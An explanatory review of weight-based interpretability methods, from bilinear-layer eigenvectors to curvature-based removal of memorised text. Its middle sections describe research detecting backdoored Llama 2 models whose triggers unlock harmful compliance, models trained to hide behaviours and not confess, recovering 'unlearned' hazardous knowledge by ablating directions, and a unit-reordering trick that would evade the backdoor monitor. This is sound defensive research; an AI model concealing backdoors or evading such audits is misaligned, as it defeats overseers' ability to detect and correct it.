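SVD covers only half of an MLP layer's calculation at a time. The write directions of the reading matrix are mixes of neurons, and the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so a singular direction doesn't pass through the layer as a unit.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoided this problem by changing the architecture. Each neuron in a bilinear layer takes two readings of its input and multiplies them, as a gated neuron does, but without applying a nonlinear function to either one. Its activation is (w·x)(v·x). If we choose an output direction and ask how much of it the layer writes, the answer is a weighted sum of such products, which we can write as

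xᵀQx.

Q is a matrix that says how strongly each pair of input coordinates contributes. We can always make it symmetric without changing the result, because the pair (i, j) and the pair (j, i) multiply the same two numbers. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that it only stretches, shrinks or reverses. If their lengths are 1 and the stretching factors, or eigenvalues, are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then

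xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Here the v's are the eigenvectors, and the equation describes the whole layer exactly, including its multiplication step. The eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix are its singular values with a plus or minus sign, so ranking the eigenvectors by the absolute value of their eigenvalues is the same as ranking them by singular value.

For example, a neuron that multiplies two inputs has eigenvalues of ½ and −½, which gives

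x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

If only one input is active, the two terms cancel. If both inputs are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0, so the neuron behaves like a logical AND.

Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a small language model trained on children's stories. One of its layers computes a feature that makes positive words more likely after a negation, as in "not bad". The feature needs two inputs, one for a negation and one for negative sentiment, and its matrix has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. Using only the eigenvectors for these two eigenvalues, the researchers predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 when the feature was active. They chose this example for its clarity, but they also found that in three language models, two eigenvectors were enough to predict most features with a correlation above 0.75 on inputs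 where the feature was active.

For a stricter check, the researchers trained a bilinear network on an image puzzle with a known answer, in which the label depends on how closely a picture of a digit resembles a particular "1" or its negative. The weights had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the target "1". In handwritten-digit classifiers, the top eigenvectors had cosine similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9 across training runs, and keeping only a handful per digit preserved nearly all the accuracy. The researchers also used eigenvectors to design patterns that made a classifier mistake other digits for a 3. These patterns worked much better than shuffled copies, which shows that the directions affect the output.

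This method is better justified than SVD of an ordinary MLP layer, but some of the earlier objections still apply. The eigenvectors must still be perpendicular, and those with nearly equal eigenvalues are still unstable. The eigenvalues also don't measure how often inputs contain each direction. Researchers must also choose the output direction. In a shallow classifier it can be the direction for a category, but in the language models the researchers took output directions from SAEs, which depend on data. The method also requires a bilinear network, whereas most current language models apply a nonlinear function in their gates. Switching to bilinear layers need not hurt performance much, since they reached an equal loss for the same training time and a slightly higher loss for the same amount of data.

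Later work removes the need for SAEs in small networks. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025), Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues introduce χ-nets, deep networks whose layers can all be analysed together as one large array of numbers. They also introduce an algorithm that ranks the networks' hidden dimensions across layers. In a three-layer network that recognises digits in photographs, the most important features, found from the weights alone, look like pen strokes and partial digits. The first two layers combine only a few features at a time, while the last combines many. The sparse connections in the first two layers emerged even though the algorithm is designed only to find a description with few dimensions. The networks are small, and the researchers expect interactions across many layers to make deeper ones harder to interpret.

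## Looking at what training changed

A network's final weights combine everything it has learned. To study one round of training, researchers can subtract the weights before it from the weights after it. Suppose a company fine-tunes a public model, and the new model starts to recommend the company's products. The two models have the same architecture, so if they respond differently to the same prompt, the difference must come from the change in the weights, apart from any randomness in how the models pick words. Researchers therefore have a reason to inspect that change even if they don't know what the new behaviour is.

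### Why subtraction helps

Call the change in a matrix ΔW, so that W_new = W_old + ΔW. For the same activation vector a, the outputs of the two versions differ by

W_new a − W_old a = ΔW a.

The matrix in the cat and dog example has outputs 3a + b and a + 3b. If fine-tuning changes the first output to 3a + 1.5b, the largest singular value in the new matrix's SVD rises from 4 to about 4.26, and its directions turn by about 2.4 degrees. An analyst would still report that the matrix mainly responds to the sum of its inputs. The difference matrix between the new and old weights has a single non-zero entry, so its SVD has one pair, which reads b and writes to the first output with strength 0.5.

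Gentile and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned CLIP. The singular vectors of the heads' value-output products hardly changed with any of the fine-tuning methods they used. But a language model judged that most singular vectors of the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights matched the new training data. After fine-tuning on pictures of flowers, the phrases describing the top singular vectors of this difference included "alpine flowers".

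The difference can also be much simpler than the full matrix. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular method, freezes the old weights and learns an update of the form ΔW = BA, where B has only r columns and A only r rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the update has at most eight read–write pairs, few enough to inspect them all. As with an attention head's query and key matrices, many choices of B and A give the same product. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity by converting every update to a standard form based on its SVD.

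The causal argument applies to the difference as a whole, so it doesn't show which direction within the difference matters. It also doesn't imply that the difference contains the entire mechanism. Fine-tuning might make a small change that activates a large circuit the model already had, and most of that circuit would then be in the original weights.

Another reason to start with the strongest directions is that training can concentrate its changes in a single one. To correct a matrix's output for an input v, training adds a multiple of g vᵀ, where g is the direction in which the output has to move. If training keeps correcting the same v, the changes add up to a single read–write pair, even if g varies. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) prove this in *Watch the Weights* for the idealised case of one repeated input. Training that always involves the same unusual phrase might come close to this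 case, but training on varied text wouldn't.

### Detecting backdoors with Watch the Weights

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the idea on models with backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular word or phrase, called the trigger, switches on. In these models, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The method works as follows:

1. Subtract the old weights from the new ones in two matrices per layer, the attention output matrix and the MLP writing matrix.
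2. Take the SVD of each difference and keep the 20 strongest write directions, which gives 40 per layer.
3. Run the model on ordinary conversations and measure the cosine similarity between each token's residual stream and each direction.
4. Record the lowest and highest similarity for each direction.
5. Flag any new conversation that falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

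False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more text. If n conversations come from the same source, the newest has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 100,000 conversations, that is 2%.

The researchers simulated normal use with 50,000 conversations from two public collections. All the backdoored models were versions of Llama 2 7B, and the researchers trained the fully fine-tuned ones themselves. The table gives the share of triggered conversations that the monitor flagged by the end of the model's reply:

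| Training method | Trigger | Flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | A phrase giving the year as 2024 | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 0.59% |
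| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | One string | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The weakest result came from a model whose triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI". The researchers blamed the frequency of these words in the ordinary conversations, which would have widened the normal ranges. When they retrained the model with three invented words, the monitor flagged 53% of the prompts before the model replied, up from 27%. But by the end of the reply it had flagged 70%, hardly more than with the original triggers, so common words may not be the whole explanation. The quality of the training data also mattered. The monitor caught only 56% of the two-word triggers with an earlier dataset that left the fully fine-tuned models partly incoherent.

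The researchers also tested whether subtraction helped by applying the same procedure to the full matrices of the five models trained by reinforcement learning. At a false-alarm rate of about 10%, the monitor caught every trigger in two of the models, 43–45% in two others, and 7% in the last, which is no better than flagging conversations at random. With subtraction, it caught at least 99% in all five. This is good evidence for choosing the difference over the full matrix.

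The evidence for strictly ranking directions by strength within the weight difference is weaker. In one model, the researchers highlighted a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. It was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so someone who inspected only the top ten would have missed it.

### Recovering what a model had unlearned

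Zhong and Raghunathan also studied three models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" something. The monitor flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of harmful requests in a model trained to answer them with nonsense. It flagged only 36% of questions about dangerous biology and computer security in the third, Zephyr-RMU.

To test whether the directions affected behaviour, the researchers removed each flagged direction from the activations as the model ran. With a sensitive setting that raised false alarms to 8.5%, Zephyr-RMU regained 77% of the points it had lost on a biology test and 39% of those it had lost on a security test, while its scores on general tests barely changed. With the ordinary setting, it regained only about a quarter of the lost biology points. With its flagged directions removed, the Harry Potter model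 mentioned the series again but attributed it to R. L. Stine. These results show that some of the directions affect the unlearned behaviour, but that removing a few of them doesn't always undo what training did.

### Auditing ordinary models

To audit three public chat models, the researchers ran a million conversations through each and collected those with the highest and lowest similarity to each direction. GPT-5.1 then summarised what ten conversations at each extreme had in common. This method would miss a backdoor if none of the conversations contained its trigger.

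The summaries mentioned emojis for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5 7B, two in Llama 3.1 8B and one in OLMo 7B. On 50 prompts that suited emojis, Qwen also used them most often, in 50% of its answers. But OLMo used them in 26% and Llama in only 6%, although Llama had more emoji directions than OLMo, so the number of directions is at best a rough guide to behaviour.

OLMo's training data are public, so the researchers could also compare the directions with the data. Requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up only about 0.1% of the data, yet three directions reflected them. Political content made up 1.7–3.7% of the data, but no directions reflected it. Mathematics made up 4.8–7.7% and was reflected in 15 directions, about 1.5% of the total. The researchers suggest that data can be present without changing behaviour much, and point out that OLMo remained poor at mathematics. This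 is plausible, but it means a mismatch with the data doesn't count against the method. Tests of behaviour are stronger evidence, and the researchers recommend relying on them.

Translating the directions into words without running any conversations is also unreliable. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) projected onto the vocabulary the top directions of three LoRA updates from models trained on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. For every update, most of the game's command words ranked first for some direction in some layer, so finding an expected word at the top of a list did little to distinguish the updates.

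### How LoRA and full fine-tuning change the spectrum

The strongest directions also depend on the training method. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. They studied RoBERTa, an older language model, on six classification tasks, and versions of LLaMA trained on code, mathematics or instruction following.

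An intruder dimension is a singular vector of the matrix after training whose cosine similarity with every singular vector of the matrix before training is below a chosen threshold. It can still lie within the space that the old vectors span. For example, an equal mix of 4,096 perpendicular vectors has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each of them.

LoRA produced many intruders among the ten strongest directions of each matrix, while full fine-tuning produced almost none and mostly made small adjustments to directions that were already strong. LoRA produced fewer intruders at high ranks, and none in a LLaMA model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048. Two settings that control the size of LoRA's updates also affected the number of intruders, even when the models were equally accurate. An analyst could therefore find different top directions in two models that perform the same task equally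 well.

Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether intruders hold what the model learned by changing the singular value of the strongest intruder in each matrix. In a LLaMA model trained on mathematics, they reduced it to 30% of its original value. Accuracy on the task fell by 0.1%, while the damage that fine-tuning had done to the model's general language ability fell by 33.3%. When they instead weakened an old direction of similar strength, the damage increased. Across training runs of RoBERTa, the number of intruders had a correlation of 0.97 with this damage but no significant correlation with accuracy on the task.

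The intruders' strength therefore reflected a side effect of training more than what training was meant to teach. The model may still need the intruders for the task, but at only 30% of their strength. The results also concern singular vectors of the new matrix, whereas *Watch the Weights* uses those of the difference between the new and old matrices. But both methods rank directions by their size in the weights, so an analyst who interprets only the largest could describe a side effect accurately and miss what the model was meant to learn.

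*VeFA* (2025) objects to the measure itself because renumbering a network's hidden units changes its singular vectors but not its function. A low similarity therefore doesn't always mean that the model has changed. Ordinary fine-tuning starts from the old weights, so there is no reason to expect it to reorder the units, but someone who wanted to hide a backdoor could reorder them deliberately. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that this would defeat their method, though the difference in weights would then be suspiciously large.

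### Differences that combine many changes

The causal argument holds for any amount of training, but the weight difference is harder to interpret when training is broader. A backdoor may add one main behaviour, while turning a base model into an assistant changes its tone, knowledge, refusals and formatting together, and each of these may not have its own direction.

In an informal test, researchers kept only the strongest read–write pair in each LoRA update. They used AuditBench, a set of 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess them. They hoped that the strongest pair would carry the behaviour and that weaker pairs would carry the training against confessing. An AI investigator had ten guesses at each behaviour. It succeeded for 85–98% of the models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but for only 18–38% of those that had learned it from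 example conversations. For another model, with 52 planted biases, the investigator made no correct guesses using the strongest pair and three using the strongest three pairs.

Changes in other models are far from low-rank. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for code, compared two versions of a 32-billion-weight model and found that the ten largest singular values accounted for only 10–19% of the squared change in each matrix. A small share of the change can still have a large effect. In models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) found that most of the improvement came from the pair of singular vectors with the largest singular value, even though this pair didn't contain most of the change.

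When training has several stages, the one that changes the weights most can hide the effects of the others. *GRRR* (2026) studied models that learned first from example answers and then by reinforcement learning. The first stage accounted for most of the size of the total change, and the second changed the weights in nearly perpendicular directions. The top directions of the total change could therefore reveal little about the second stage. Subtracting the weights saved between the stages from the final weights would isolate the second stage's change, but companies that release a model often keep those intermediate weights private.

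Another way to narrow the difference is to fine-tune the same model twice, on examples of opposite behaviours, and subtract one set of weights from the other. *Steering language models with weight arithmetic* uses this method to isolate a behaviour from other changes that both runs share. However, the researcher has to choose the behaviour in advance, and avoiding that choice is the main advantage of looking at what training changed.

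### Weight differences with known answers

For most fine-tuned models, nobody has a complete list of what changed, so it is hard to show that a plausible description is wrong. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, avoid this problem by introducing known changes themselves. They define a task called WeightDiffQA, which is to answer a question about how a given model differs from a fine-tuned version of it. Making a pair of models with a known difference is much easier than working out an unknown one, so researchers can produce thousands of test cases.

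Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT) trains a model to describe how training changed it. For the main experiment, the researchers made 4,760 rank-1 LoRA updates. Each made the model bring up a particular topic, but only after a secret trigger. For example, one version of Qwen3-8B brought up basketball only when a message began with a code starting with 432. The researchers then trained one further LoRA update, the interpreter, on 4,660 of these cases and kept the other 100 for testing. In each training step, they added the interpreter to one of the altered models, asked "What topic were you trained on?" and adjusted only the interpreter's weights to make the correct answer more likely.

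A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. On Qwen3-4B, DIT averaged 4.76, although the question didn't include the trigger. Asking the altered model directly scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. DIT also scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character, which it hadn't been trained on. It did about as well as an idealised test in which the questioner already knew the trigger.

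In a second experiment, each update came from 100 news stories based on the same headline, and an interpreter trained to produce the headline scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B. But the interpreter trained on topics scored only 1.25 on headlines, and the one trained on headlines scored 1.22 on topics, so neither had learned to describe weight changes in general. The topic interpreter worked well on higher-rank LoRA updates. On updates from full fine-tuning, it stayed accurate for Gemma3-4B but did worse for Qwen3-4B.

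When Goel and colleagues trained DIT to report the trigger, a three-digit code, instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five models. They suggest that a model can reveal a hidden topic by producing it, whereas finding the trigger requires working backwards from the output to the input. Detecting this failure required knowing the correct codes, because a wrong code looks as plausible as the right one.

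DIT uses the whole weight difference at once rather than choosing directions within it, so a correct answer shows what the model learned but not which weights encode it. Goel and colleagues also don't know whether the interpreter responds mainly to the changed weights or to the activations they produce.

Later work trained interpreters on a wider range of cases. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, in *Introspection Adapters* (2026), trained an interpreter on several kinds of behaviour, and it identified the hidden behaviour at least some of the time in 50 of the 56 AuditBench models. *WaXup* (2026) improved such interpreters by merging fine-tuned models to create extra training cases. *LoRAcles* instead feeds the LoRA weights into a separate language model trained to answer questions about them. Its training cases come from LoRA updates trained on small sets of ordinary documents, so nobody has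 to invent a behaviour for each one.

Planted changes may be easier to detect than those in ordinary models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after training on a narrow subject. The difference in their activations on the first few tokens of random text revealed the subject. Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data. High scores on narrowly trained models may therefore overstate how well a method would work after broader training.

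## Ranking weights by their effect on outputs and loss

Researchers can rank weights by ablating each one and measuring how much the model's outputs or loss change on some text. This bases the choice on what the network does, whereas ranking by size can mislead. A large change to the weights can be a side effect of training, as with LoRA's intruder dimensions, and a large singular value can correspond to inputs that the matrix seldom receives. Ablation takes far more computation than reading the weights, and the results depend on the text.

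### Interference weights in toy networks

When features share dimensions, some of the virtual weights between them are interference weights, which don't help the model and may harm it. In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) first studied these weights in a network that squeezes 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recovers them. The network only has to copy each feature, so of its 10,000 virtual weights, only the 100 that connect a feature to itself are useful. When they trained the network twice from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

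A cut-off by size might work in such a simple network. For a closer match to a language model, the researchers trained a second network to compute mixtures of its features, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Its useful weights varied in size, and their range overlapped with that of the interference weights, so no cut-off could separate the two.

Olah and colleagues considered two definitions of interference. One compares each virtual weight with its ideal value, roughly the value it would have if the network didn't have to share dimensions. The other is based on whether removing the weight increases the loss. For a weight of 0.8 with an ideal value of 0.5, the interference is 0.3 under the first definition, but the whole weight counts as useful under the second if removing it increases the loss.

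Neither definition is practical for a large model, because ten million features form 100 trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues tried measures that need less computation, such as a weight's size, its average effect on the later unit and how often it has any effect. These measures looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit to the loss they captured than by how many useful weights they found.

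### A small transformer with 331 million virtual weights

Turner and colleagues looked for interference weights in a real language model, though a tiny one. It has one layer, 2.9 million weights and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They left out normalisation, so every direct path through the model is a fixed product of matrices. For units they used the 4,096 tokens in the vocabulary, the 1,024 positions in the text, the 4,096 output logits and, in place of neurons, 4,096 transcoder features. Six kinds of virtual weight connect these units:

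| Connection | Calculation | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token or position to logit | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Token or position to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Token or position to logit, through one of four heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Token or position to feature, through one of four heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
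| Pairs of tokens or positions in a head's attention score | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

The expanded version has about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of weights in the transformer. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, it gives exactly the same outputs as the transformer. But the virtual weights all come from the same 2.9 million numbers, so researchers can remove a single virtual weight only in the expanded version.

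### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is how much the model's predicted probabilities change without it. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Its unit, the nat, is also the unit of the loss. To save computation, they use an approximation:

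effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a lists how much the weight adds to each token's logit, and p lists the probabilities the model gives those tokens. Var_p(a) is the variance of the additions, with each token counted in proportion to its probability, and E is the average over all positions in the text. A weight that adds the same amount to every logit scores zero, as it should, because only differences between logits affect the probabilities.

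If a weight affects the logit of just one token, its score at a single position is

½ p(1 − p)a².

Suppose one weight adds 3 to the logit of a token whose probability is 10⁻⁶. It scores ½ × 10⁻⁶ × 9, or about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ nats. Another weight adds only 0.5, but to a token whose probability is 0.5. It scores ½ × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.03 nats, nearly 7,000 times as much. The approximation is less accurate for large additions. The exact divergences are about 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.031 nats. Scores are also averaged over the text, so if the second weight is active at only one position in 1,000, its average score falls to about 0.00003 nats.

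The researchers also measure a weight's helpfulness, the average rise in the loss when they remove it. Unlike effectiveness, helpfulness shows whether the weight makes the predictions better or worse. In the second example, removing the weight lowers the token's probability from 50% to about 38%. The loss rises by 0.28 if that token comes next and falls by 0.22 if another token does. The weight is therefore helpful if the token comes next in more than about 44% of such cases, and harmful if less often. A weight that raises the logit of a token that never comes next can only increase the loss, but if the token's probability is 10⁻⁶, the increase is at most about a millionth of a nat.

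Turner and colleagues estimated the effectiveness of every virtual weight from 537 million tokens of training text. Helpfulness is harder to estimate because most weights help at some positions and hurt at others, and the small net effect takes a lot of text to measure. They measured helpfulness for selected weights and for random samples.

### When the largest weights are misleading

The training text includes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" in capitals, which the model splits into pieces, the last two of which are "IN" and "E". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to a next token raises the logit of "utions". In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only increase the loss. The increase is small because other paths through the model keep the probability of "utions" very low. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".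 When the researchers sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

A weight's size is sometimes a good guide to its effectiveness. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to a Chinese full stop and to pieces of Chinese characters. These weights are very helpful, and sorting by effectiveness hardly changes the top of the list. A feature for the ends of European words, especially French ones, has misleadingly large weights to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves those down, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

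Effectiveness also helped the researchers explain a feature that is active on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but position information arriving through the attention heads nearly cancels their input. The most effective weights are mostly negative and come from the line-break token and other kinds of blank space. In code, attention supplies a similar amount of input at line breaks and at other blank spaces, and the negative weights keep the feature off at the other blank spaces.

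### How many virtual weights the model needs

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The loss rose by only 0.0001 nats with 45% of them removed, about 0.01 with 70% removed, and 0.07 with 85% removed, compared with a total loss of about 3.4. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss far more at every stage.

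The most effective weights were nearly always helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective helpful weight of each kind was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, so effectiveness doesn't distinguish them there.

Even after this filtering, far too many weights remain for anyone to read. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, which suggests about 158 million in the whole model, though many of the estimates are too close to zero to be sure of the sign. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of all virtual weights provide 90% of the total benefit. That is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times as many as the original transformer has, and keeping 99% of the benefit would take 13.6%.

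They concluded that better scores won't make the model much simpler as long as it is described in terms of these tokens and features. A different set of units might make it simpler. For example, if the model first sorts tokens by language or part of speech, a few connections between those groups could replace thousands between single tokens. Some of the transcoder's features also had several meanings, which may have added connections. The result comes from one very small model whose loss was still falling when training stopped, so the shares in a large model could be quite different.

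### WeightLens

WeightLens, one of the two methods in *Circuit Insights*, treats a connection as meaningful only if its weight is much larger than the others. The threshold is three standard deviations from the average for connections between transcoder features and four for connections to tokens. The reasoning is that such connections tend to hold across contexts, as two did for the feature that responds to the word "all".

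To describe a feature, WeightLens collects the tokens with unusually strong direct connections to it, and adds the tokens that describe any strongly connected earlier features. It then runs the model on each token alone and keeps those that activate the feature. This produced descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. On most measures, these descriptions were as good as those written from examples of text that activates the feature.

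The two studies agree that a large weight may not indicate a meaningful connection. The tokens with the strongest direct connections to the "all" feature were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", and none of them activated it. A feature for lists of frequently asked questions was strongly connected to a feature for insects that live on plants. For this reason, WeightLens checks its candidates by running the model.

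WeightLens discards smaller weights before checking whether a token activates a feature by itself, whereas Turner and colleagues found helpful weights of every size. WeightLens would probably do badly on the line-break feature, because it looks for tokens that switch a feature on, and the important weights there keep the feature off. The check can also mislead. One Gemma feature responds to code for drawing graphs and has a strong connection from a feature for words such as "plots". WeightLens dropped those words because they didn't activate the feature by themselves. It kept "receptor", which did activate the feature but is only part of the explanation.

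The "utions" weight is weaker evidence against WeightLens than it seems. The weights from "IN" to the 4,096 possible next tokens roughly follow a normal distribution, and the largest of 4,096 normally distributed values usually lies within four standard deviations of the average. So WeightLens might not have counted "utions" as an outlier, even though it has the largest weight. A rule that selects every unit's ten largest weights will always include some like this, whereas a cut-off based on outliers can select none.

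### Describing when a single weight matters

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, from July 2026, applies ablation to a model's ordinary weights and asks whether a short description can predict where each one matters. For every weight in a sample from the MLP layers, the procedure was:

1. Set the weight to zero, run the model on a collection of text and measure how much the predictions change at each position.
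2. Take the positions that account for 90% of the total change. Show them to a language model, with eight tokens on each side, and ask for a description and a short program that identifies such positions.
3. Repeat the request up to 100 times and keep the program that scores best.
4. Score that program again on new text.

To score a program, the researchers restore the removed weight only at the positions the program selects as important, then only at the other positions. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it at the selected positions leaves a rise of 1, those positions account for 90% of the effect. If restoring it only at the other positions leaves a rise of 9.5, they account for 5%. The score is the lower of 0.90 and 1 − 0.05, so this program scores 0.90, above the pass mark of 0.75. The researchers exclude programs that select more than half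 of all positions, so a program that picks positions at random would score at most 0.5.

The researchers tested two sparse models, in which training had set about 98–99% of the weights to zero, and two ordinary dense ones. The table gives the share of non-zero weights that passed. For the strictest test, they scored each program on ten new text samples and required its average score to be reliably above the pass mark.

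| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. The table also shows how much repeated testing matters. A fair number of the dense models' weights seemed to have simple explanations on the text used to write the programs, but hardly any passed the strictest test.

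A weight's effect on the loss was a useful guide to whether the weight could be described. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001 passed the strictest test. The dense models had very few weights with effects that large. This may partly explain their low pass rates, because tiny effects are hard to measure and even harder to describe.

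Some descriptions split a neuron's function into narrower ones. For example, one neuron in the Python model is active on numbers and has nine non-zero input weights. Different weights mattered for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

The pass rates also depend on what the programs can express. One weight helps the Python model avoid closing a quotation too early. The best program describing that weight scored −0.98 when it could examine only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also look back up to eight tokens. Changing the language model that wrote the programs changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. A description that passes predicts when a weight matters but doesn't explain what the weight computes. Other work has also found that circuits in weight-sparse models can look clear without being faithful to the model.

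### From removing weights to curvature

Removing weights one at a time is too slow for models with billions of them. Researchers can instead estimate the effect from the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss bends as a weight changes. At the end of training, the loss should be near a minimum, where its slope is close to zero. Changing a weight by a small amount d then raises the loss by about ½hd², where h is the curvature. Setting a weight of size w to zero is a change of w, so it should cost about

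½hw².

For example, removing a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 4 raises the loss by 0.5, while removing a larger weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.1 raises it by only 0.2.

Two early methods, Optimal Brain Damage (1989) and Optimal Brain Surgeon (1993), used curvature to decide which weights to delete from a network. Turner and colleagues call their effectiveness score a direct descendant of these methods. The formula has the same form, with a² in place of w² and p(1 − p), the curvature of the loss with respect to a logit, in place of h.

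The full table of curvatures, called the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of weights. Even for a model with 2.9 million weights, that is more than 8 trillion entries. Researchers often use the Fisher information matrix instead, which they calculate from products of gradients. At a minimum of the loss, the two agree on average. Researchers don't need correct answers to calculate the Fisher matrix, because they can sample outputs from the model's own predictions.

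The Fisher matrix is just as large, so it needs a further approximation. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) handles each weight matrix separately, using two small tables. One records how the activations entering the matrix vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its output. The main directions of the first table are read directions, and those of the second are write directions. The curvature of a read–write pair is the average squared activation along the read direction times the average squared gradient along the write direction.

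This addresses both main weaknesses of ranking by singular value. A pair ranks highly only if typical inputs have a large component along its read direction and the loss is sensitive to its write direction. However, the directions now depend on the text used to compute the activations and gradients.

### Memorised text and reasoning

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues used K-FAC to look for the weights that models use to reproduce their training text. Earlier studies had found that the loss on a memorised example is sharply curved, so a small change to the right weights stops the model from reproducing it. We might therefore expect to find memorisation in the directions with the highest curvature.

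Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire argued that averaging curvature over many examples should rank shared mechanisms above memorised passages, even when memorised passages have higher curvature on individual examples. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages, and each has a curvature of 100 along its own direction and zero along the others'. Averaged over all the passages, the curvature along each of these directions is 0.1. A direction that every passage uses, with a curvature of 1 each time, still averages 1.

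To test this, they edited the language model OLMo-2 7B. They measured curvature on about 20 million tokens and rewrote the matrices in three of the model's MLP layers as sums of read–write pairs. They then kept the pairs with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. The table compares this edit with removing small singular values and with BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that needs examples of the text the model should forget. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

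| Version of the model | Memorised passages recited exactly | Historical quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Low-curvature pairs removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Small singular values removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

None of the edits used the quotations, so results on them show whether a method removes memorised text in general. Curvature did much better than BalancedSubnet on the quotations, but hardly better than singular values. Its lead over singular values was clearer in the 1B version of the model, which recited 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the singular-value edit. The researchers also tested both edits on an image classifier trained with some wrong labels. Both removed nearly all the memorised labels, but the classifier gave the correct label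 for 66.5% of the mislabelled images after the curvature edit, compared with 58.9% after the singular-value edit.

The evidence therefore favours curvature over singular values, though only slightly in the largest model. Merullo and colleagues also didn't fix the rule entirely in advance, because they tried different layers and used known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

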